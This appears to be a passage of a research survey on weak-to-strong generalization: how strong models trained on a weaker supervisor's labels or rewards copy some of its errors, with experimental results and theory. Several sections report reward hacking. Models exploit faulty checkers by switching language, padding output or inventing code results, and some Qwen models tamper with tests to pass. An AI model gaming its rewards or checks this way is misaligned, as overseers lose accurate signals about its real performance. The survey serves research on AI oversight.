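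The basic effect also appears in models not made by OpenAI. EleutherAI, a research group, had a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervise a Llama model with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, though the gains varied a lot between datasets. Burns and colleagues also found the effect in image recognition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 56.6% of the pictures correctly, and a stronger model trained on its labels got 64.2% right. With correct labels the stronger model reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 42%. This student had seen no labels in pretraining, so it can't simply have remembered the answers.

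The students still do worse than they could with correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) attributes this gap partly to wrong labels and partly to what the weak teacher can't represent and therefore leaves out.

### Three signs of copying

A low PGR doesn't prove that a student copied anything, since the student may just have learned little. Burns and colleagues looked for copying in three other ways.

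The researchers tracked the student's accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once. Models that overfit have usually memorised examples they saw many times, but this student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the supervisor's general tendencies. Stopping at the best moment gave a PGR on the language questions about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Finding that moment required the correct answers, which a real developer wouldn't have. Stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels gained only about 5 points, presumably because those labels contained the same kinds of mistake.

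*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that language models from three series overfit to wrong weak labels on two mathematics benchmarks, so this problem isn't confined to the GPT-4 family.

The second sign was that the strong model agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was correct. With plain finetuning, this happened in all three kinds of task and at every model size.

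Finally, the researchers compared students of different sizes and found that larger ones repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This is surprising because larger models are better able to fit whatever labels they get. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least when training data is limited.

Larger students copy fewer mistakes, even though the pairs with the biggest difference in size are the ones that overfit. A likely explanation is that a large student can answer more questions correctly early in training, so it has more accuracy to lose. It could pick up some of the supervisor's mistakes as training goes on and still end with fewer than a small student.

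Students that repeat a wrong answer may still hold the information needed for the right one. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model was finetuned and 78% after it was finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So finetuning on weak labels taught the students some of the supervisor's mistakes, but it also made the correct answers easier to extract.

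### Errors that the student can reproduce

To find out which mistakes students copy, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they understood completely. They took a mid-sized model's internal representation of some science questions, which gives each question a long list of numbers called features. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

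A high score means one answer and a low score the other. The student could use all *d* features, but the supervisor could use only the first part of them. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, by giving the other features zero weight. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 57.6% with 10 features to 84.5% with 1,000.

The student trained on these labels barely improved on its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

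The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. The random mistakes largely cancelled out, much as parents' inconsistent grammar mistakes can for a child learning from them.

A third version combined random and systematic errors. The researchers took the supervisor with 300 features, which was 80.3% accurate, and flipped between 1% and 10% of its labels at random. A student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory that Li and Cai summarise would predict.

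These experiments used simple classifiers and a single dataset. To test whether whole language models behave the same way, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Future models may be much better at predicting what their human supervisors would say, which would make copying easier.

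### Six sets of equally accurate labels

Burns and colleagues' experiment with equally accurate labels used six sets for each dataset. The wrong labels fell on different questions in each set:

- the questions that a real weak supervisor got wrong
- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

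The final results varied widely. The researchers also tracked how the students learned during training. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout and did not learn the mistakes. With a real supervisor's errors, they often improved for a while and then started to learn the mistakes. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster. A language model can easily tell a long question from a short one, so "give the opposite answer if the question is long" is a simple rule to learn.

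A real supervisor's mistakes therefore fall somewhere between random noise and an obvious rule. This explains why accuracy could rise and then fall in the main experiment, because the student first relied on its existing knowledge of the subject and only later learned the less obvious pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this explanation, the student initially assigns a higher probability to the truth than to the supervisor's way of answering, but the training data fit the supervisor's way of answering better. With enough data, the better fit outweighs the initial probability, and the student shifts toward the supervisor's answers.

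It also means that tests with random errors are too easy. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak teachers and their data often have systematic biases, for example ones linked to demographic groups. People who rate AI outputs probably make systematic mistakes too, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one.

### Supervisors that resemble their students

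If a student copies the mistakes it can easily reproduce, one might expect more copying from a supervisor that thinks in a similar way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. In its simplest form, it is

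similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version also accounts for how confident the models are and which wrong answers they give.

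Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from training when they were less similar to their supervisors beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but this overstates the relationship. Gain was measured from the student's own starting score, so a student that began badly had more room to improve and probably also differed more from its supervisor. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which means that similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. They also stress that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains, which would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

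Their breakdown of individual answers is more direct evidence about copying. They looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the same strong model got right when trained on correct labels. The student answered 71.9% of these correctly. On yes/no questions, that means it repeated about 28% of the mistakes that it could have avoided with better labels. This figure leaves out questions that are too hard for the strong model whoever trains it. (Goel and colleagues used a training method meant to reduce copying, so plain finetuning might have produced a higher figure.)

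Students also learned useful things from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right but a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. A student that ignored its supervisor whenever they disagreed would presumably lose some of this benefit.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, developers who use one AI model to train another will find it harder to choose a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's.

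### When the supervisor gives rewards

So far the student has learned from labels that give the answer. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. For mathematics and programming, the checker is often a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the code on some tests. The model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and a common method gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

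advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the checker accepts one attempt out of four. That attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and the others have about −0.6. Training makes the accepted attempt more likely and the others less likely. If the checker accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

A wrong label gives the model a wrong answer to copy, but a checker can only reinforce answers the model has already produced. So the model can learn a checker's mistake only if it produces a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

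Random mistakes mostly make learning slower. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, then right answers earn a reward with probability 1 − *b* and wrong answers with probability *a*. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With *a* and *b* both at 20%, J is 0.6, so right answers still get higher rewards on average than wrong ones. When J is zero, rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that J was only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards.

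Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, carried out the closest counterpart to the experiments with six sets of labels. They trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the OLMo family, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then gave the checker different faults:

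| What the checker did wrong | What happened |
|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected some answers at random | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | The model stopped using the format, then learned normally |
| Rejected every answer in English | Much slower learning; Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector |
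| Accepted answers that were roughly right | Learning stalled below the normal level |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalled below the normal level |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to almost zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the model wrote after them. A model that begins with "Certainly" can go on to solve the problem as usual. But when the word "python" earned a reward, the model began to write code and then made up the results, since it had no way to run the code. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to all outputs containing a trigger. If a trigger was common at the start and this average was negative, accuracy tended to collapse. If the average was positive, learning tended to stall. Rare triggers with a negative average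 usually disappeared before they did any harm.

Removing some of a checker's mistakes can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted roughly right answers to accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed all their answers in one direction.

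These were artificial faults in a simple task, but similar things happen with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model checker that tended to approve any answer that began with a typical opening for reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs from the model it was checking consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Other systematic mistakes do little harm because the model being trained can't exploit them. When researchers trained a model with programming tests that missed some bugs, the model received more rewards than it deserved, but its accuracy on new problems did not suffer.

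### Can a model learn from meaningless rewards?

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported results that seemed to show the supervisor hardly matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also improved the model a great deal.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and again finds large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but almost none for a Llama model. It attributes the difference to the Qwen model having already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model completed only 3.8%. The gains also largely disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition,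 whose problems are too recent for the model to have seen. Part of the improvement may not reflect better mathematics, because a mismatch in how the test presented the questions probably made the untrained model's score too low.

Researchers disagree about what the random rewards do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they push the model towards recalling stored answers. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping, a rule that limits how far each training step can change the model, strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also discusses clipping, and describes random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. It maintains that its training data do not overlap with Qwen's. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

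In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the same OLMo model, saved at different points in pretraining, learned from identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One improved more than the other, so at least some of the effect must come from the learner rather than from lucky rewards. Together, these studies suggest that almost any training can bring out abilities, or memories, that a model already has, but none shows a model learning mathematics from rewards that contain no mathematical information.

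### Training on wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect and removed the 16.4% that were correct or possibly correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, depending on the test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

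The wrong labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, which seems to have made them easy to learn. During training, the model received about two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, because the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make, so training does little to make it try better answers. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

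Zhu and Kang present their results as refuting the claim that models tolerate bad labels, but the drop they measured is similar to the one in the earlier experiment. Their model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with wrong labels on half the problems, while a different Qwen model lost about 4 points in the earlier experiment when researchers reversed 40% of the rewards. The two experiments also introduced different kinds of error. A wrong stored answer makes the checker reject correct attempts, but the checker still rejects most wrong ones. Reversing the reward for a question also makes the checker accept every wrong attempt.

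Human mistakes matter more for the original problem, but few researchers have tested their effect directly. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders label data for a strong model. Zhu and Kang instead studied BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated ordinary questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. They checked 600 examples, found errors in 372, and corrected those. They then trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a test whose errors other researchers had fixed.

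This shows that capable models don't fully overcome human annotators' mistakes. It doesn't show how many of those mistakes they copied, because a wrong label can also hold a model back when its correct answer goes unrewarded. The annotators also weren't weak supervisors in the usual sense, since other people could find and correct their mistakes. The loss in performance was fairly small, considering that 62% of the labels were wrong.

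### What depends on the model

In every model family mentioned here, students outperform their supervisors while copying some of their mistakes. The pattern of the supervisor's errors also matters both in finetuned GPT-4 models and in Qwen and OLMo models trained by reinforcement learning, although the experiments had little else in common.

Other findings are less general. The evidence that larger students copy fewer mistakes comes from the GPT-4 family. Large gains from random rewards occur mainly in Qwen models, especially Qwen2.5-Math. Models also vary in how well they tolerate random mistakes. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. In another study, random mistakes lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, partly because of how the researchers set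 up the training.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Their findings about reinforcement learning with faulty rewards may therefore not apply to other models. In one experiment, researchers trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, then gave them programming tasks in which they could tamper with the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, soon began to cheat.

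### Conditions that favour copying

Copying is more likely under these conditions:

- The student can predict where the supervisor will go wrong. Students quickly learned mistakes that fell on the longest questions, but often kept improving when equally many mistakes fell at random.
- Repeating the supervisor takes less effort than answering the question. PGR fell to almost zero when each question came with the supervisor's answer.
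- The student already leans towards the same mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned rewards far more easily from its own wrong answers than from correct ones. The link between similarity and smaller gains in Goel and colleagues' study points the same way, but less firmly.
- The student is less capable. Smaller students in the GPT-4 family repeated more of their supervisors' mistakes than larger ones did.
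- Training continues for too long. Students much larger than their supervisors often became less accurate before they had finished a single pass through the data.
- In reinforcement learning, the model already tends to produce something that the checker wrongly accepts. Rewarding the word "python" was disastrous for models that sometimes wrote code anyway, while rare habits that led to wrong answers usually disappeared.

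## What does theory say about which errors are passed on?

Students tend to copy the mistakes they can easily reproduce. For some simple kinds of student, theorists can calculate exactly how much of a supervisor's error the student will copy. Their proofs don't cover finetuning a whole language model, but they explain how two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students.

### A student that can only learn straight lines

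Imagine two students that predict one number from another and can learn only straight lines. The correct answers for the inputs 1 to 4 are 10, 20, 30 and 40, which lie on a line. Each student has a different supervisor and learns the line that best fits that supervisor's labels for these inputs.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – |
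| Supervisor A | 13 | 19 | 29 | 43 | 5 |
| A's student | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 1 |
| Supervisor B | 13 | 21 | 31 | 43 | 5 |
| B's student | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 4 |

Both supervisors are off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so each has a mean squared error of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Their students' errors are 1 and 4.

Supervisor A's errors combine a constant shift, which makes every label 1 too high, with a bend that adds 2 at each end and subtracts 2 in the middle. The student can only fit a straight line, so it copies the shift but not the bend. Supervisor B's labels have a shift of 2 and a bend of only 1, so its student copies more error.

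In symbols, let f be the correct answers, e the supervisor's errors and g = f + e its labels. P is the operation that replaces any set of answers with the closest set the student can learn. Then Pe is the part of the error within the student's reach, and Qe = e − Pe is the part outside it. If ‖e‖² is the mean squared error,

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

This is Pythagoras' theorem, with the two parts as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. For supervisor A it gives 5 = 1 + 4, and for supervisor B it gives 5 = 4 + 1.

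A student trained on the labels learns Pg = Pf + Pe. Here the truth is within the student's reach, so Pf = f and the student's error is exactly Pe. The PGR, calculated from squared errors, is therefore the share of the teacher's squared error that lies outside the student's reach, which is 0.8 for A's student and 0.2 for B's.

If the truth is partly out of reach, the student makes some errors even when it learns from correct labels. Call the mean square of those errors F, which is the error of the strong ceiling. Li and Cai give the general formulas:

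student's error = F + ‖Pe‖²

improvement on the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − F

In an example with the same split of 1 and 4 and with F equal to 2, the students' errors are 3 and 6. The second student does worse than its supervisor, whose error is 5. A student improves on its supervisor only if it drops more error than its own limitations add.

### Misfit and gain

The idea goes back to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed internal representation of each input, and finetuning as training only a simple final layer on top of it. They then measure the misfit, the mean squared difference between the trained student's answers and its supervisor's labels. In the example above, the misfit is 4 for A's student and 1 for B's, exactly as much as each student improved. Charikar and colleagues prove that,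 when the truth is within reach,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof is mostly geometry. Training finds the point closest to the labels among those the student can reach, so no small step from there towards the truth can lead closer to the labels. The directions from the student to the truth and to the labels must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart. In a triangle with an angle that wide, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, which gives the inequality. The argument requires the set of points the student can reach to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

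Researchers can measure misfit without correct answers, which makes it an attractive sign of improvement. Charikar and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which models predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, and the gain closely followed the misfit. They also had eight weak models each train a student, and picked the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On one dataset, this rule chose the best student, which had an error of 1.07. According to the inequality, that error should have been at most about 0.90, so the inequality's assumptions held only roughly. The rule also needs some correct answers, because it uses each supervisor's error.

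A large misfit can also mean that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues made the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit showed how much accuracy the student had lost. The same happened when they gave both models much less pretraining data, because the simpler network then learned a better representation than the deeper one it was supervising. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore indicates improvement only if the student can come close to the truth.

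These proofs apply to predicting numbers with squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for training language models. They also partly relax the convexity requirement by considering mixtures of several strong models.

### Labels that clash with their neighbours

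A student may also drop an error that it could fit, because fitting it would mean getting similar questions wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with film reviews. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they appear equally often.

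A student that sees only word counts can copy this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring all others. Lang and colleagues instead trained a student on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways. Suppose a review complains that it is incredible anyone paid to see the film, and the rule wrongly labels it positive. The rule correctly labels other reviews that make the same complaint using the word "horrible". SentenceBERT represents all these reviews in nearly the same way, so the student can't easily copy the one wrong label without also getting the others wrong.

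Two conditions make this work. Correctly and wrongly labelled examples must often be neighbours, which Lang and colleagues call expansion, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. They then prove a limit on the student's error, which in simplified form is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for treating neighbours differently

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, and c measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. When c is above two-thirds, the middle term is negative and lowers the limit.

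Lang and colleagues estimated c by using language models to paraphrase reviews:

| | Estimated c | Rule's error rate | Student's error rate (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no improvement on positive ones, where the mistakes were more common and less closely connected to correct labels. Similarly, when a supervisor is wrong about a whole group of similar questions, the student has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from, so these errors are much harder to correct than isolated ones.

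### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

A third supervisor, C, gives labels that are always exactly 2 too high. Its mean squared error is 4, which is lower than supervisor A's 5. But a straight line can be 2 too high everywhere, so C's student copies the whole error and ends with a mean squared error of 4, while A's student ends with 1.

Averaging supervisors doesn't solve the problem. The most accurate mixture of A and C is 40% A and 60% C. Its error is 3.2, lower than either supervisor's. But a student trained on this mixture is 1.6 too high everywhere, so the student's error is 1.6² = 2.56, higher than if it had learned from A alone.

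Li and Cai prove that such a mixture can be any number of times worse for the student than the best mixture, measured by error above F. In a simulation, they ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They leave open how large the difference is with real supervisors.

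### Two worlds that look the same

Choosing well among supervisors requires knowing how much of each one's error the student can represent. Li and Cai use two imaginary worlds to show that comparing supervisors' and students' answers can fail to reveal this, even with a huge number of unlabeled questions.

In both worlds, each question has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors answer

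g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

and their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The only difference is the correct answer, which is ½u + v in the first world and −(½u + v) in the second. The mean squared errors follow from these formulas:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Supervisor 2's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

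In the first world, a developer who has only supervisor 1 should use its answers directly, because training a student on them makes the error larger, but in the second world the developer should use the student, which is better. The best mixture also changes, from five-eighths of supervisor 1 to three-eighths. The developer can't tell which decision is right from any amount of unlabeled data, because the questions, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical in both worlds.

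One reliable clean label would settle this case, because the correct answers in the two worlds always have opposite signs. Real choices usually take more. For a method that estimates the best mixture of m supervisors from n clean labels, Li and Cai show that the student's expected error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most

v × (m − 1) / n

where v is an upper limit on the mean square of the labels. With five supervisors and 400 clean labels, the excess is at most 1% of v. The size of the student's representation doesn't appear in the formula, so choosing among supervisors can take far fewer clean labels than teaching the student the whole task with them. Once there are enough clean labels to teach the task directly, the weak supervisors may no longer help. Clean labels chosen at random may also miss rare kinds of question, on which the supervisors could differ.

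### What the calculations assume

Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and to a linear learner that is the same for every supervisor. "Linear" means that training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. This holds when finetuning adjusts only the final layer, with fixed training settings, but generally fails when finetuning changes the whole model. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

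Even some linear learners don't divide errors as neatly as the straight-line student does. Developers often use regularization, which discourages extreme answers to prevent overfitting. Li and Cai give an example in which the correct answer is 1 and the learner halves whatever answer its supervisor gives. The learner answers 0.5 if the supervisor is right, but if the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the learner correctly answers 1 because the two errors cancel out.

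### What if a student can represent every error?

More capable models can represent more, including more mistakes. If a student could represent all of a supervisor's errors, Qe would be zero and the student would copy them all. The theory therefore seems to predict that the strongest students will gain nothing, but in the GPT-4 family, larger students copied fewer mistakes.

The Bayesian account of how students drift towards their supervisors' answers can quantify this objection. Suppose the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it should give the true answer rather than the supervisor's answer. Both hypotheses predict the correct labels equally well, but each wrong label is twice as probable if the student should be imitating the supervisor. After ten wrong labels the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of imitation.

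A student may be unable to imitate a weak model perfectly even if it has all of the weak model's hypotheses. Suppose a weak model thinks that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, and finds the two equally likely. If we draw its predictions one at a time, they look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that considers only "always heads" and "always tails" can't reproduce them. But a strong enough student would also consider a fair coin, so it could still learn to imitate the weak model.

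A Bayesian learner could instead treat weak labels as soft evidence, which moves the odds less than a normal observation would. The total effect of the labels has to have a limit. Halving the effect of every label doesn't set one, because the student then needs only twice as many labels to reach the same conclusion. If the first label counts in full, the second counts half, the third a quarter and so on, the labels can never lower the odds by more than a factor of 4, from 1,000 to 250. But the student also learns less from correct labels, and someone has to decide in advance how much the supervisor's evidence can count in total.

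### Limits on data and training

In practice, students see a limited number of labels and train for a limited time, and both limits can prevent copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes a linear student that has the same abilities as its teacher and is trained until it fits every label. With m labels, the student can learn only within m dimensions, which may be too few to reproduce the teacher's errors. The student can beat the teacher at an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it also fails to learn the truth, and with too many it can fit the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models in which Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern. Beyond some point, extra labels from a weaker teacher reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much more capable.

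Stopping early limits the student in a similar way. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes such a student as intentionally "weaker", because taking fewer training steps lets it filter out some of the teacher's noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. At some stopping times, for certain simple tasks, the student's error is roughly proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. At other stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

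A student that learns new features can improve on its teacher more than one with a fixed representation can. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a simplified version of image recognition in which some clues are easy to learn and others hard. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be easy and the tail hard. The weak model can use only the easy clues and guesses at random when a picture has only hard ones. Many pictures contain both, and the weak model labels these correctly because of the face, so the student can learn from them what a tail looks like. It can then give the right answer for pictures that show only a tail, even though the weak model labelled half of them wrongly.

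With plenty of data, this student labels almost every new picture correctly, even though its predictions still differ from some of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training the student until it fitted all the labels, its error rose back to nearly the weak model's level.

### Where pretraining comes in

Oh and colleagues' student starts with random weights. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a harder kind of task, on which a student with a random start fails even if all its labels are correct. In their model, learning is a search for the right direction in a space with very many dimensions, and pretraining puts the student near it at the start. From there, training pulls the student towards the truth, while the supervisor's systematic errors may push it away. At a distance d from the truth, the net pull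 is at least

μd − φ

where μ is a positive constant and φ is the most that the systematic errors can push. The pull weakens as the student gets closer. When d falls to φ/μ, the formula no longer guarantees any progress. More labels of the same kind don't change this limit, because they contain the same systematic errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also finds that the weak model's error limits how close the student can get.

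Yao and colleagues' guarantee covers only students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network. In their simulations, students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. They also tested hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining, and only the later ones beat their supervisors. This supports the idea that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that language models follow the formula.

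### Can a strong model clean up the labels first?

In label refinement, a developer shows the strong model some weak labels as examples, has it write new answers, and trains on those instead of the weak labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, neither label refinement nor training directly on weak labels converges on the truth, even with unlimited data.

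In one theory, a pretrained model is a mixture of ways of answering, such as different personas. The developer wants one of them, and the weak labels are imperfect examples of it. Training directly on the labels also teaches the strong model the weak model's faults. Refinement avoids some of this, because the strong model uses the examples only to infer which persona the developer wants. But this inference is rarely certain. If the strong model gives the right persona a probability of 90%, about 10% of its new answers will come from the wrong ones, and asking it more questions won't change that share.

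Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised method that does converge. It identifies the personas in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, matches them up, and uses the strong model's version of the persona the developer wants. This works only if the personas can be distinguished from the data and each weak persona resembles its strong counterpart more than any other.

In a small experiment, Somerstep and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona using labels from four weaker models. Training it directly on those labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while a simple version of the idealised method did both. They say this method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where it's much harder to say what the "personas" would be.

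### What this means for full finetuning

Full finetuning changes a model's internal representation, so the student no longer has a fixed reach and the split into Pe and Qe isn't exact. The split should still be a good approximation when finetuning changes the model only slightly, because the model then behaves almost like a linear learner. For larger changes, the theory offers only rough predictions. A well-pretrained student should learn the truth before the supervisor's errors, and should copy an error sooner if the error follows a feature the student already represents. Both predictions fit the experiments with GPT-4 models.

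Larger students may copy fewer mistakes because better pretraining makes the truth easier to learn, and this matters more than their greater ability to fit errors. The proofs don't show that this will remain true for students far more capable than their supervisors, or provide a practical way to predict which mistakes a particular language model will copy. Human raters probably prefer confident answers, and a language model may copy this bias because it can probably represent how confident an answer sounds.

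## How far does the comparison between pupils and models hold?

Pupils and strong models both tend to copy errors that follow a pattern, but they usually start with different knowledge. A pupil who is taught a misconception about the seasons often doesn't know the correct explanation, whereas a strong model has probably seen it in pretraining. The table compares them on five points that affect copying.

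| | Pupils | Models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned errors | Learn predictable errors; young children often drop random variation | Learn predictable errors; random ones mostly cancel out | Mostly |
| Existing knowledge | Often lack the right concept | Often have it from pretraining | No; this is the largest difference |
| Reliability of the source | Start to judge it by about age four | Ordinary finetuning ignores it | Only if developers supply the information |
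| Rewards | Sometimes agree in public but not in private | Can learn to agree because training rewards it | Partly |
| Knowledge beneath the answer | Old misconceptions survive beneath correct answers | Correct information can survive beneath wrong answers | Partly, but in the opposite direction |

### Random errors and shared errors

In the experiments with invented languages, young children often settled on the most common form, while most adults reproduced the proportions they had heard. A model can do either, depending on how its developers set it up. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500.

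They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as its predicted probability suggests. Lowering the temperature favours the likeliest move. With two possible moves, and a predicted probability of p for the first, the model chooses the first with probability

p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

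where τ is the temperature. Suppose that players find the good move 70% of the time and blunder 30% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions also finds the good move 70% of the time when τ is 1, but 84% of the time when τ is 0.5, and 97% when τ is 0.25. The model's predictions are the same in all three cases. Some of the five- and six-year-olds were in a similar position, because they accepted the rarer determiner as correct but used it less often than they had heard it.

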